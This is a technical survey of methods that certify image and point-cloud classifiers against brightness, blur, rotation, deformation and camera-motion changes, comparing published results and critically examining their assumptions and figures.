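When blur kernels are continuous, their variances add exactly. Software samples the kernel at whole pixels, which introduces a noticeable error for narrow blurs. On a row of pixels, two blurs of width 0.5 give a combined centre weight of 0.64, while a single blur of the matching width, 0.71, gives 0.56. For two blurs of width 1, the weights agree to within 0.0001.

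Whether translations combine exactly depends on how the gap at the image's edge is filled. They do if pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. Li and colleagues state that translation is also additive with reflection padding, which fills the gap with a mirror image of the photograph, but not if the gap is black. However, reflection padding does not restore pixels that have left the frame. If a row contains a, b, c and d, moving it one place to the right discards d. Moving it back fills the last place with a mirrored b or c, although the two moves should cancel. TSS draws a Gaussian shift and rounds it to whole pixels. The rounding causes no error as long as the attacker also moves the image by whole pixels.

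The number of whole-pixel translations is finite, so one can also test each of them, as VeriVis does, with any border treatment. Li and colleagues reported a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 50.0% with smoothing and 43.2% with enumeration, for shifts of up to 100 pixels. Enumeration gives a definite answer for every image, so the gap must come from the classifiers and not from loose bounds.

### Training on the random copies

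Training the base network usually involves augmenting the data with random transformations from the same distribution that the vote will use. Li and colleagues also penalize the network for giving different predictions on different random copies of the same photograph (consistency regularization). Smoothing needs no bounds in the loss, so briefly fine-tuning an existing ImageNet network can be enough.

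In the 2021 experiments, an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 19.6% under an attack that tried random brightness changes of up to 40%. The smoothed classifier was 70.4% accurate under the same attack, and its certified accuracy was 70.0%, so the certificate covered nearly every image that withstood the attack.

The amount of noise has to match the range. These are some of the ImageNet results from 2021:

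| Certified range | Noise | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | standard deviation 0.3 | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Brightness, up to 40% | standard deviation 0.5 | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| Blur, variance up to 36 | mean 5 | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, variance up to 36 | mean 10 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| Blur, variance up to 36 | mean 20 | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | standard deviation 20 | 70.0% | 0.0% |
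| Translation, up to 100 pixels | standard deviation 30 | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | standard deviation 40 | 70.0% | 55.4% |

The result for translation is zero because 100,000 copies can certify a shift of at most about 3.8 standard deviations, which is only 76 pixels here. For blur with a mean of 5, the network would have to be right on 99.96% of the copies, compared with 98.6% for a mean of 10.

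Blurring lowers clean accuracy much more than changing brightness does, because it destroys detail that the network needs. Certifying a wider range of blur therefore lowers accuracy on sharp photographs, which are the most common kind in ordinary use.

### Gamma correction and numerical certificates

TSS needs a separate derivation for each combination of transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these derivations with a numerical procedure for any resolvable transformation and any smooth noise distribution.

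One example is gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power γ, brightening or darkening the middle tones. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their exponents. For example, squaring a pixel value of 0.5 gives 0.25, and raising that to the power 0.5 gives 0.5 again. Values between 0 and 1 stay in that interval, so clipping never changes them.

A chain of resolvable transformations is not always resolvable. Gamma and contrast form a resolvable chain because (c × x)^γ equals c^γ × x^γ, but gamma and brightness do not, because a second shift and power applied to (x + b)^γ cannot in general be rewritten as one shift and one power.

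The procedure tracks e, the share of wrong votes, as the attacker's parameter β moves away from the value that leaves the image unchanged. At that value, e is at most 1 − p, and the attack can succeed only if e reaches one half. Korzh and colleagues bound the growth rate of e by a product s(e) × g(β). The certificate holds as long as the integral of g along the path to β is smaller than the integral of 1/s from 1 − p to one half. For brightness with noise of 0.3 and p = 0.9, the integral of 1/s is 0.38 and g is 1, so the certificate holds for changes in β smaller than 0.38, as before.

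To find the growth rate, the procedure constructs the worst possible base classifier. It draws random parameters, sorts them by how quickly their probability rises as β changes, and assigns the errors to those that rise fastest. It does this on a grid of β values and interpolates between them. The resulting functions depend on the transformation and its noise, and the same functions can be used for all test images. For combined contrast and brightness changes, computing them took 170 seconds. Certifying 500 ImageNet images with 1,000 copies each took another 1,350 seconds, compared with 1,675 for TSS.

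Korzh and colleagues compared certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images in 2023:

| Change and range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Blur, parameter 1 to 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Contrast 0.6 to 1.4, brightness up to 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Translation, up to 56 pixels each way | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Brightness up to 0.2, translation up to 56 pixels each way | 0.46 | 0.02 |
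| Translation up to 3 pixels, blur 1 to 3, brightness up to 0.1, contrast 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.20 | not reported |

The difference for brightness is about five images, which is not evidence of a better method. For additive changes with Gaussian noise, the TSS formula is already optimal for a given vote share, and the numerical procedure should give the same answer. The large gaps for translation must therefore have another cause, such as different networks, a different shape of the range or numerical error. The brightness and translation result also conflicts with the listed settings. A shift of 56 pixels in both directions is a diagonal distance of 79 pixels, or 2.64 times the listed noise of 30. With 1,000 copies, the largest shift that can be certified is 2.46 standard deviations, so the 0.46 can hardly apply to the whole square of shifts.

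The comparison gives no TSS result for the four changes together, although Li and colleagues had reported 32.8% for wider ranges in 2021, using up to 100 times as many copies. The new method's 0.20 is therefore not an improvement on TSS. The gain is clearer for gamma correction with exponents between 1 and 2, where the new method certified 0.66 of the images, compared with 0.54 for an earlier smoothing method by Muravev and Petiushko.

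The numerical certificates also need more care than the closed formulas. Korzh and colleagues found that the estimated functions hardly changed once they used enough samples, but this does not bound the error. They mention a statistical inequality that could bound it, and a strict certificate would have to subtract that bound from the budget. Each check also covers the path from the unchanged image to one parameter value, so a finite grid of checks leaves gaps in a box with two or more parameters.

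### Rotating points instead of pixels

Rotation of an image is not resolvable because the rotated image must be resampled onto the pixel grid. A laser scanner in a car records a point cloud, which is a list of positions in space. Rotating a point cloud only changes the coordinates and requires no resampling, so two turns of 15 degrees about the vertical axis exactly equal one turn of 30 degrees, apart from computer rounding.

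In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) used this to certify such rotations with the same Gaussian formula as for brightness. On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 classes, their classifier used 64 points per object and reached a certified accuracy of 81.3% for rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction, which covers every rotation about that axis. With 1,024 points and rotations of up to 3 degrees, smoothing reached 90.5%, compared with 32.3% for DeepG3D, a verifier based on linear relaxation. As the number of points grows, the relaxation becomes less precise, while the smoothed network becomes more accurate.

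Avoiding resampling does not always make a direct certificate possible. Rotations about arbitrary axes combine into another rotation, but its parameters are not the sum of theirs. For example, turning an object 10 degrees about one axis and then 10 degrees about another does not equal a 20-degree turn about an axis between them. The distribution of the combined rotation becomes too complicated to certify directly.

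Tapering, which narrows an object towards one end, does not even combine into another taper. It multiplies the horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz, where z is the height. Two tapers multiply them by

(1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z) = 1 + (θ₁ + θ₂)z + θ₁θ₂z²,

and no single taper produces the term in z². For tapering and general rotations, Chu and colleagues instead tested many parameter values and added random noise to the coordinates to cover the values in between. This certified 69.2% of the objects for rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis.

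## Random smoothing for rotation, scaling and other inexact cases

Rotating a photograph by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 15, because each rotation resamples the image and the second works from values the first has already averaged. The first rotation also pushes parts of the corners out of the frame, and rotating back does not restore them.

A row of five pixels can show the effect of resampling. If the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 moves half a pixel to the right, linear interpolation averages neighbouring values and gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second move of half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, but a single move of one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The difference between these two results is the interpolation error, and its ℓ2 norm is 0.61.

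Rotation therefore falls outside the smoothing certificates for brightness and Gaussian blur, which need two changes to combine exactly into one.

### A vote within a vote

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, bound the interpolation error and use pixel noise to make it harmless. If the attacker rotates by γ and the classifier by a random angle β, the error is

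T(T(x, γ), β) − T(x, β + γ).

Suppose the ℓ2 distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle never exceeds E. For each random angle, the classifier adds Gaussian pixel noise to many copies of the rotated image and takes a vote among them. If this inner vote has a certified ℓ2 radius of at least E, it returns the same class for both images. An outer vote over the random angles then behaves as if rotations added up exactly, so the Gaussian formula for brightness also applies to the angle.

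The inner vote requires a large majority. On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues used E = 0.45 and pixel noise of 0.25, so the network had to be right on more than 96.4% of the noisy copies of a rotated image. On ImageNet, with E = 1.20 and noise of 0.5, it had to be right on more than 99.2%. To keep E small, they darkened the edges of the picture, where rotation loses information, and blurred it slightly, because interpolation error is largest in fine detail.

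The bound E may fail for a small share ρ of the random angles, as long as the certificate accounts for these failures. With two classes, the certified angle becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(p − ρ). For σ = 30 degrees and p = 0.9, a ρ of 0.001 lowers it only from 38.4 to 38.3 degrees.

Running time is a bigger problem, because the sample counts of the two votes multiply. With 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies of each, one MNIST digit needs two million runs of the network, which took 22 seconds in 2020. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 200 angles raised the share of images certified for rotations of up to 30 degrees from 19% to 25%, but it also raised the time per image from 90 to 351 seconds.

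### Heuristic, distributional and individual guarantees

The simplest defence, which Fischer and colleagues call heuristic, ignores the interpolation error and takes only the outer vote. It gives no guarantee against rotation, but it works well against attacks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 91% accurate on unchanged images and 26% accurate when an attacker chose the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees. Voting over 1,000 rotated copies raised accuracy under this attack to 85% without retraining.

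For a distributional guarantee, the method certifies each known, unrotated test image against later rotation. The share of images it certifies should be similar for new photographs from the same source. DeepG and the other deterministic methods for rotation also give this kind of guarantee.

In use, however, a classifier may receive an already rotated image when the original is unavailable. An individual guarantee states that this particular image gets the same class as its unknown original. The two guarantees hardly differ for pixel noise, since a large enough ball around the received image also contains the original. They do differ for rotation, because rotating the received image back does not recover the original pixels.

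For a purely distributional guarantee, Fischer and colleagues estimate E separately for each test image, which gives the smallest values. They can also choose one E from the training images and estimate the share of photographs for which it holds. This gives individual guarantees too, but only for that share, which was at least 99% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In both cases, interval arithmetic bounds the error over all the attacker's angles, and splitting the range of angles tightens the bound. Computing this bound took too long on ImageNet, so they instead used the largest error at ten randomly drawn angles. They found that the two methods gave similar values, but the ImageNet certificates formally hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. The table gives their corrected results from 2020 because an implementation error affected the figures in the conference version.

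| Dataset, rotations up to 30 degrees | One E for all images | Separate E for each image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 22% |
| ImageNet, random angles only | 9% | 16% |

The CIFAR-10 entries are not directly comparable, because the first used four times as many random angles. On ImageNet, the second entry had that advantage, and the single E covered at least 97% of images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with the same image size, the method with a single E reached 61%. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the base network's robustness to noise limits the method more than image size does.

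### Working back to the original image

To give an individual guarantee without relying on typical photographs, the classifier has to bound the error without access to the original image. Fischer and colleagues do this by computing an interval for each original pixel that contains every value the pixel could have had.

Interpolation makes each received pixel a weighted average of four original ones. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9, and one original pixel contributed to it with a weight of 0.6. The other three have a total weight of 0.4 and values between 0 and 1, so together they contributed at most 0.4. The first pixel therefore had a value of at least (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

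The angle is unknown, so the calculation must allow for every weight that a possible angle could produce. Several received pixels usually constrain the same original pixel, so the method intersects the intervals they give. It can then repeat the calculation with these narrower intervals instead of the full range from 0 to 1. Fischer and colleagues did this ten times.

Splitting the attacker's range into small pieces also lets the method discard some of them. If any pixel's interval is empty for a piece, no original image could have produced the received one at those angles, so the method discards that piece.

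Once all possible originals are enclosed, interval arithmetic gives a bound E for the received image. Fischer and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees. The classifier was right on 82% of the attacked images, and for 81% the method certified that the original would have received the same class. When digits were instead shifted by up to one pixel in each direction, 75% were classified correctly and 59% were certified. Computing the bound for shifts took 14 seconds per image, compared with 0.26 for rotations, because the method could rule out fewer candidate originals. Fischer and colleagues gave no such results for larger images, where the intervals become a greater obstacle.

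### Certifying a grid of angles

For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues' TSS drops the random angles and smooths only with pixel noise, which adds up exactly. The image is then resampled only by the attacker's rotation, so there is no second resampling to account for.

The method rotates the original photograph to a grid of angles α₁, …, α_N and takes a vote over noisy copies at each. It then needs the distance from the image at any angle in the range B to the nearest image on the grid:

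M = max over α in B of minᵢ ‖T(x, α) − T(x, αᵢ)‖.

If the vote at every grid angle returns the correct class with a certified ℓ2 radius larger than M, the balls around the grid images cover all the rotated images between them. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and M = 0.5, the correct class needs more than 84% of the vote at every grid angle. If a finer grid reduces M to 0.25, the threshold falls to 69%, but the vote has to be repeated at more angles.

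To bound M, Li and colleagues place many intermediate angles in each gap of the grid and compute the squared distances from the images rotated by those angles to the grid images on either side. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the squared distance can rise between two intermediate angles. To calculate this constant for rotation, they multiply each pixel's distance from the centre by the largest brightness and the largest brightness difference that its source position can pass over, then add up the results. They also paint everything outside the largest centred circle black, so that corners entering and leaving the frame cause no jumps.

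For CIFAR-10, a typical setting had 556 grid angles and 200 intermediate angles per gap. The method takes the network's votes only at the grid angles and uses the roughly 110,000 intermediate images just to measure distances. These measurements took less than two seconds per input image, and the resulting M is valid for any network.

The votes take longer, at up to 10,000 noisy copies per grid angle. The method only needs to show that each radius exceeds M, so it stops drawing copies once it has done so, and it abandons certification of the image at the first angle that fails. Certifying an ImageNet image still took about 200 to 2,000 seconds on 2021 hardware.

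The amount of pixel noise again has to match the task. These are the ImageNet results from 2021, for rotations of up to 30 degrees and scaling of up to 30% in either direction:

| Pixel noise | Rotation: clean | Rotation: certified | Scaling: clean | Scaling: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

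The 30.4% holds against every angle in the range, unlike Fischer and colleagues' earlier 16%, which was for random angles. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% lowered it only to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 70.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for up to 30 degrees. DeepG, limited to 1,000 seconds per image, certified 10.6% for up to 30 degrees.

Pixel noise greatly lowers accuracy on ImageNet, however. The smoothed classifier was 46.2% accurate on unchanged images, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network on the same images. Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, accuracy was 37.8% for the smoothed classifier and 37.0% for the ordinary network. Under scaling attacks, the ordinary network did better, with 49.8% against 36.4%. Only the smoothed classifier has a proven minimum accuracy, but these attacks provide no evidence that smoothing made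 it more robust in practice.

The later TinyImageNet results from the deterministic tool Super-DeepG cover only rotations of up to 5 degrees.

### Replacing the transformation with a network

The TSS grid needs a Lipschitz constant derived by hand for each transformation. This is difficult for zoom blur (which averages copies of a picture at different magnifications), lens defocus blur and pixelation (which merges blocks of pixels). *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) instead trains an image-to-image network to imitate the transformation and derives the certificate from that network's structure.

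Their surrogate has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the transformation parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes back into an image. Hao and colleagues found that F₁ could be a linear function, Aθ plus a constant, without making the imitation worse.

The sum in the middle brings the surrogate close to a transformation whose parameters add up. If an attacker's transformation with parameter ξ shifts the image's code by exactly Aξ, a second transformation adds its own shift. In general, the code moves somewhat differently. D is the size of this mismatch per unit of ξ, measured as the norm of a difference between derivatives.

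To cover the mismatch, the classifier adds two kinds of Gaussian noise, one with standard deviation σ₁ to the parameter and one with standard deviation σ₂ to the code. With two classes, the certified radius is

R = Φ⁻¹(p)/M*, where M* = max √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²),

and the maximum runs over the parameter range. When D is 0, this reduces to the usual σ₁Φ⁻¹(p). For σ₁ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that radius is 0.64. A mismatch of 0.2 with code noise of 0.1 lowers it to 0.45. More code noise would win back some of the radius, but the network then has to classify noisier pictures.

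So far the certificate applies to the surrogate, while the attacker uses the real transformation. Hao and colleagues prove that if the two differ by less than ε in ℓ2 distance, and ε is small enough, the radius for the real transformation is at least

R × (1 − cε).

The constant c depends on how steeply the surrogate's layers respond to their inputs, not on the classifier. If cε is 0.1, the radius of 0.45 shrinks to about 0.41.

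Hao and colleagues consider the loss negligible in practice and report their results after correcting for it. A strict certificate needs an ε that holds for the given photograph at every parameter value in the range, and an error measured on sampled images and parameters does not guarantee that. M* has the same problem, because a maximum found by searching may be too low. The wildfire study *veriFIRE* has a similar gap between a blur model and the neural network that imitates it.

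No method in the comparison had certified any images for the transformations in this table. The results are from 2022, and each transformation's range is in its own units.

| Transformation and range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, up to 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur, up to 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation, up to 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |
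| Rotational blur, up to 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |

On CIFAR-10 with defocus blur, an attack adapted to the smoothed classifier reduced its accuracy to 25.5%, half a percentage point above the certified figure, so the low certified figure is not due to a loose bound. An ordinary network was 16.6% accurate under attack. For pixelation, the smoothed classifier was 49.2% accurate under attack, so at most about 4% of the images were robust but uncertified.

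Hand-derived bounds still do slightly better where they exist. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6%, five percentage points less than TSS. Hao and colleagues suggest that this is because TSS uses a more careful Lipschitz bound.

### Changing the coordinates before resampling

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) obtains much higher figures for rotation by defining the attack differently. It treats a deformation as a displacement of each pixel's coordinates. The classifier adds random noise to the deformation's parameters, computes the displaced coordinates and interpolates the photograph once.

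Their certificate also adds the attacker's change to the parameters before the interpolation, so an attack of 10 degrees and a random turn of 5 degrees become a single 15-degree rotation of the original photograph. The network's answer is then a function of the total parameter, and the smoothing formulas hold for any such function. The deformations do not have to combine exactly, so the method covers all affine changes (six parameters for any mix of rotation, scaling, shearing and translation) and smooth warps built from a few waves.

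For uniform noise between −λ and λ on a single parameter, the certified change is λ × (p − q), where p is the top class's share of the vote and q the runner-up's. With λ = 20 degrees, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the certificate covers 16 degrees.

The certificate assumes that the original photograph is available and that resampling happens only once. If an attacker has already rotated the picture, the classifier's own random rotations resample it a second time. The theorem does not cover the resulting error, so the vote becomes a heuristic defence, like the outer vote of Fischer and colleagues. Alfarra and colleagues note that their results are not directly comparable with those of TSS or Fischer and colleagues because the threat models differ.

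| Method | CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees | ImageNet | Condition on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, 2020 | 37% | 16%, up to 30 degrees | on ImageNet, random angles only |
| Alfarra and colleagues, 2021 | 91.8% | 39%, up to 10 degrees | a single resampling |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 70.6% | 30.4%, up to 30 degrees | none on the choice of angle |
| Hao and colleagues, 2022 | 65.6% | not tested | a valid bound on the surrogate's error |

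The 91.8% therefore does not mean that Alfarra and colleagues found a more robust classifier than Li and colleagues did. Alfarra and colleagues' network also avoids the extra noise that the other three methods need. Fischer and colleagues add this noise to the pixels, as do Li and colleagues, while Hao and colleagues add it to the surrogate's code.

They also offer a version that displaces every pixel independently. This gives a 32x32 image 2,048 parameters, and the certificate covers only displacements whose combined ℓ2 length is within a bound. Shifting the whole image by one pixel produces a length of 32 pixels, so this version mostly certifies deformations too small to see.

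### Bounding the failure rate instead

*CC-Cert* (2021) makes a weaker claim. It bounds the probability that a network fails when the transformation parameters are drawn at random from a stated distribution, so the network may still be wrong at some parameter values.

Interpolation error is much less of an obstacle to a claim of this kind, which doesn't require two rotations to combine into one. Each random draw produces one transformed image, including any resampling, cropping and rounding by the software, and the network either classifies it correctly or does not. An engineer can also estimate the ordinary network's failure rate without adding pixel noise or replacing the network with a vote.

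*PROVEN* (2018), an earlier framework for pixel changes, derives probabilistic guarantees from linear bounds on the network. When the pixel changes are independent random variables, it certifies larger changes at 99.99% confidence than worst-case analysis does, because thousands of pixels almost never all change in the most harmful direction by chance. Rotation lacks this advantage because a single angle moves all the pixels together. If the network fails on 1% of the angles in the range, it fails on a uniformly random angle 1% of the time.

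Relying on a failure rate requires a known distribution, no attacker, and a system that can tolerate occasional errors. Sorting slightly crooked scanned documents could meet all three conditions, because each page lands at its own angle and a clerk can correct a misfiled one.

A video camera is a harder case, even without an attacker. At 30 frames per second, a failure rate of 0.1% means one wrong frame every 33 seconds on average. The system could discard isolated errors by comparing neighbouring frames if each frame's angle were independent, but a camera knocked out of line keeps nearly the same angle from one frame to the next. If the network fails at that angle, it may go on failing until someone straightens the camera. A certificate for every angle in the range rules out such failures for the images it covers.

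## Certificates for camera movement

When software rotates or scales a photograph, each pixel's shift depends only on its place in the picture. When the camera itself moves, the shift also depends on how far away the object in that pixel is. In the standard pinhole model, a point X metres to the right of the lens axis and Z metres in front of the lens appears in the column

u = f × X/Z,

measured from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Rows follow the same rule.

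Suppose the focal length is 500 pixels and the camera slides 10 cm to the right. A post one metre away moves 50 pixels to the left in the picture, while a house ten metres away moves only 5. This difference is called parallax, and no rotation, scaling or shearing of the photograph can reproduce it.

When a camera moves, a post in front of a house can hide a strip of the house that was visible before and reveal another strip that is not in the original photograph. New scenery also enters at the edge of the frame. The photograph alone therefore does not determine the new image, so every certificate against camera movement needs extra information or an assumption about the scene. Some methods assume a flat scene, some use measured 3D points, and some use a complete 3D model.

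Depth has no effect if the camera only turns about the centre of its lens. All points on a line through the lens centre share one pixel before the turn and still share one afterwards, so no object starts or stops hiding another. Only the new scenery at the border is unknown. But real mounts seldom turn exactly about this point. If the lens sits 10 cm in front of the pivot, a turn of 5 degrees also moves it sideways by 9 mm.

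### Flat scenes

Traffic signs, road markings and runways are nearly flat. Two camera views of the same flat surface are related by a homography, which sends the pixel at (u, v) to

((h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃)/w, (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃)/w), where w = h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃.

Rotation, scaling, shearing and translation of a picture always keep w at 1, but in a homography w can vary across the picture, which makes nearer parts of the surface look larger.

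In 2026, Durand and colleagues derived these coefficients from the camera's pose and used them to certify networks. For two pictures from the same camera, the matrix of coefficients is

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its translation, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on n or d, so a certificate against pure rotation also holds for scenes that are not flat.

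Yaw is a turn to the left or right. After a yaw of ψ, the pixel at (u, v), measured from the image centre, gets its value from this position in the original photograph:

u₀ = f × (f sin ψ + u cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

v₀ = f × v/(f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

The table gives three source positions for a focal length of 100 pixels and a yaw of 5 degrees.

| New position (column, row) | Source position | Horizontal shift |
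|---|---|---|
| (−50, 20) | (−39.5, 19.2) | 10.5 |
| (0, 20) | (8.7, 20.1) | 8.7 |
| (50, 20) | (61.4, 21.0) | 11.4 |

The three pixels are in the same row of the new picture, but their sources lie on a sloping line, so a square sign turns into a trapezoid.

Some camera movements produce image changes that older methods already cover. Roll, a turn about the lens axis, rotates the image. Driving straight towards a flat sign that faces the camera scales the sign's image, so a certificate for 5% magnification covers the approach from 21 to 20 metres, apart from effects at the image border.

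When a level camera views a road surface, moving the camera sideways shears the image of the road, changing its height stretches the image vertically, and moving it forward causes a true perspective change.

### Bounding the pixels of a turned camera

Durand and colleagues enclose each pixel curve as Batten and colleagues do, by fitting line segments to samples and shifting them by a Lipschitz bound on how far the curve can cross them. The new difficulty is that the denominator f cos ψ − u sin ψ can reach zero, which sends the source position to infinity. This happens when the turn would point a pixel's line of sight at right angles to the original viewing direction. For the cameras in their experiments, that occurs only at angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they certified.

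Away from that angle, the source column moves at the rate

du₀/dψ = f × (f² + u²)/(f cos ψ − u sin ψ)².

With a focal length of 100 pixels, and before the camera turns, the rate is 1.7 pixels per degree at the centre and 2.2 at 50 columns from the centre. On any range of angles that excludes the critical angle, the rate is highest at one end, so the method gets a valid Lipschitz constant without a search.

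The implementation is also faster than the one by Batten and colleagues, mainly because it processes pixels in parallel and needs fewer branch-and-bound steps. For image rotations of 5 degrees, computing the bounds took 7 seconds instead of 88 on MNIST and 99 seconds instead of 910 on CIFAR-10. The bounds were less than 1% tighter at 5 degrees and up to 7% tighter at 20 degrees.

In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected the code, which had left the slope of the bounding line out of the Lipschitz constant. This omission can make the constant too small, and the shifted line may then cross the pixel curve instead of bounding it. Certificates from the uncorrected code may therefore have been unsound, although the method as described is sound.

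### What the flat-scene method certified

Durand and colleagues applied the method to networks from the verification competition VNN-COMP, using 100 images per dataset and one kind of camera movement at a time. They filled missing parts of each image with black. The table gives the share of images certified in 2026.

| Movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
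| Roll | 0 to 5 degrees | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 0 to 5 degrees | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0 to 5 degrees | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 0 to 1 metre | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 metre | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Height | 0 to 1 metre | 53% | 24% | 0% |

On MNIST, the certified share was 76% for yaw turns of up to 1 degree, 57% for up to 3 degrees, 25% for up to 5 degrees and 0% for up to 10 degrees.

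These angles depend on an assumed focal length, because the handwritten digits were not photographed with a camera. Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that made the turns look reasonable. The critical angle of 72 degrees corresponds to a focal length of about 1.5 image widths. At that focal length, a yaw of 5 degrees shifts an MNIST digit by almost 4 pixels, and a yaw of 10 degrees shifts it by almost 8, more than a quarter of the image width. By comparison, DeepG's MNIST certificates for translation covered 2 pixels.

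The ranges in metres also depend on the camera's assumed height. Sideways movement acts as a shear in these experiments, so the method treats even digits and traffic signs as pictures lying on the ground. Moving 1 metre sideways slants the picture by half a pixel per row at a height of 2 metres, but by only a tenth of a pixel per row at 10 metres.

The networks may fail less often than the low certified shares suggest, because the verifier processed each range whole. Durand and colleagues recommend splitting the range for larger movements but did not report results from doing so.

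The traffic-sign figures are the hardest to interpret. Of the 600 queries for this network, 178 timed out, and verification took about an hour and a half on average. Durand and colleagues note that the network is already known to be fragile under simple pixel attacks. The zeros are therefore poor evidence about traffic-sign recognition in general, because they come from one weak network for small images.

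### Borders and runways

After a turn, part of the new picture shows scenery that the photograph did not include, and the software has to invent it. Durand and colleagues compared ways of filling this border on CIFAR-10:

| Yaw range | Black | Grey | Repeat the edge pixels | Mirror the picture | Wrap around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 degrees | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 0 to 5 degrees | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

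At 2.5 degrees, repeating or mirroring the photograph instead of padding it with black raised the certified share by 8 percentage points. A hard black edge is an unusual image feature, so some failures under black padding may have little to do with perspective. Mirroring did not change the results for the traffic signs.

A real camera would record none of these borders. If a pedestrian stands just outside the frame, the turned camera records the pedestrian, but the certificate covers only a picture with an invented edge. Using a photograph wider than the network's input would avoid this problem, since the photograph itself could supply the missing strip.

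The most practical test used a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. Durand and colleagues trained it on 32x32 images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, with random rotations, shifts and perspective distortions but no robustness objective. It classified about 91% of the test images correctly. The method certified only 16% of the attempted images against camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% against turns of 1 degree.

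Turning the camera by 1 degree shifts such a small image by almost a pixel, if the focal length is again about 1.5 image widths. Moving the camera 10 cm should have much less effect, because a point 500 metres away shifts by only 0.01 pixels. If the assumed distances were realistic, the tested images were nearly identical, and some of the 84% without a certificate probably lack one because the bounds were loose or time ran out, rather than because the answers were wrong. The published shares do not separate these cases.

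### Smoothing over camera positions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, replaced the assumption of a flat scene with a dense point cloud, which records the position and colour of many points in a room. They projected the cloud into the camera to produce the image from any nearby position. Points at different depths shift by different amounts, and near points cover far ones, so parallax and occlusion are correct wherever the cloud is complete.

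The classifier takes a vote over images from randomly drawn camera positions. Because the computer projects every image directly from the same points, with no second resampling, moving the camera 4 cm forward and then another 3 cm gives exactly the image for 7 cm. The Gaussian formula for brightness therefore applies to movement along one axis. If the random movements have a standard deviation of 10 cm and the network is right on at least 90% of them, the correct class keeps its majority for any shift below 12.8 cm. The formula also applies to turns about a single fixed axis.

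In 2022, Hu and colleagues reported 81.7% certified accuracy for camera movements of up to 10 cm forwards or backwards on MetaRoom, an indoor dataset made for these experiments. They also tested the method on a robot arm with a camera on its hand. The published dataset covers six kinds of camera motion and stores point clouds, camera poses and the cameras' internal parameters for certification.

A robot receives only one image, but the vote requires many more from slightly different positions. To get them, the robot must carry a 3D record of its surroundings or move its camera. Brightness is much easier to handle because the classifier can make the extra images just by adding a number to each pixel.

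### Pixel noise at a grid of positions

Projecting a dense point cloud for every vote is slow, because a certificate that uses 10,000 votes requires 10,000 projections of the room. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, therefore adds the noise to the pixels instead of the camera.

The method certifies a grid of camera positions, as TSS does with rotation angles. At each position, it projects the image and takes a vote over noisy copies of the result, which need no further projection.

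For example, a range from −10 to 10 cm at 1 mm spacing needs 201 projections, no matter how many noisy copies the votes use.

Each vote has to tolerate the pixel changes between neighbouring camera positions. These changes are harder to bound than those from rotation, because a surface can disappear behind another when the camera moves a fraction of a millimetre, and the pixel then jumps from one object's colour to another's. The grid has to be fine enough to control these jumps, which depend on the layout of the room.

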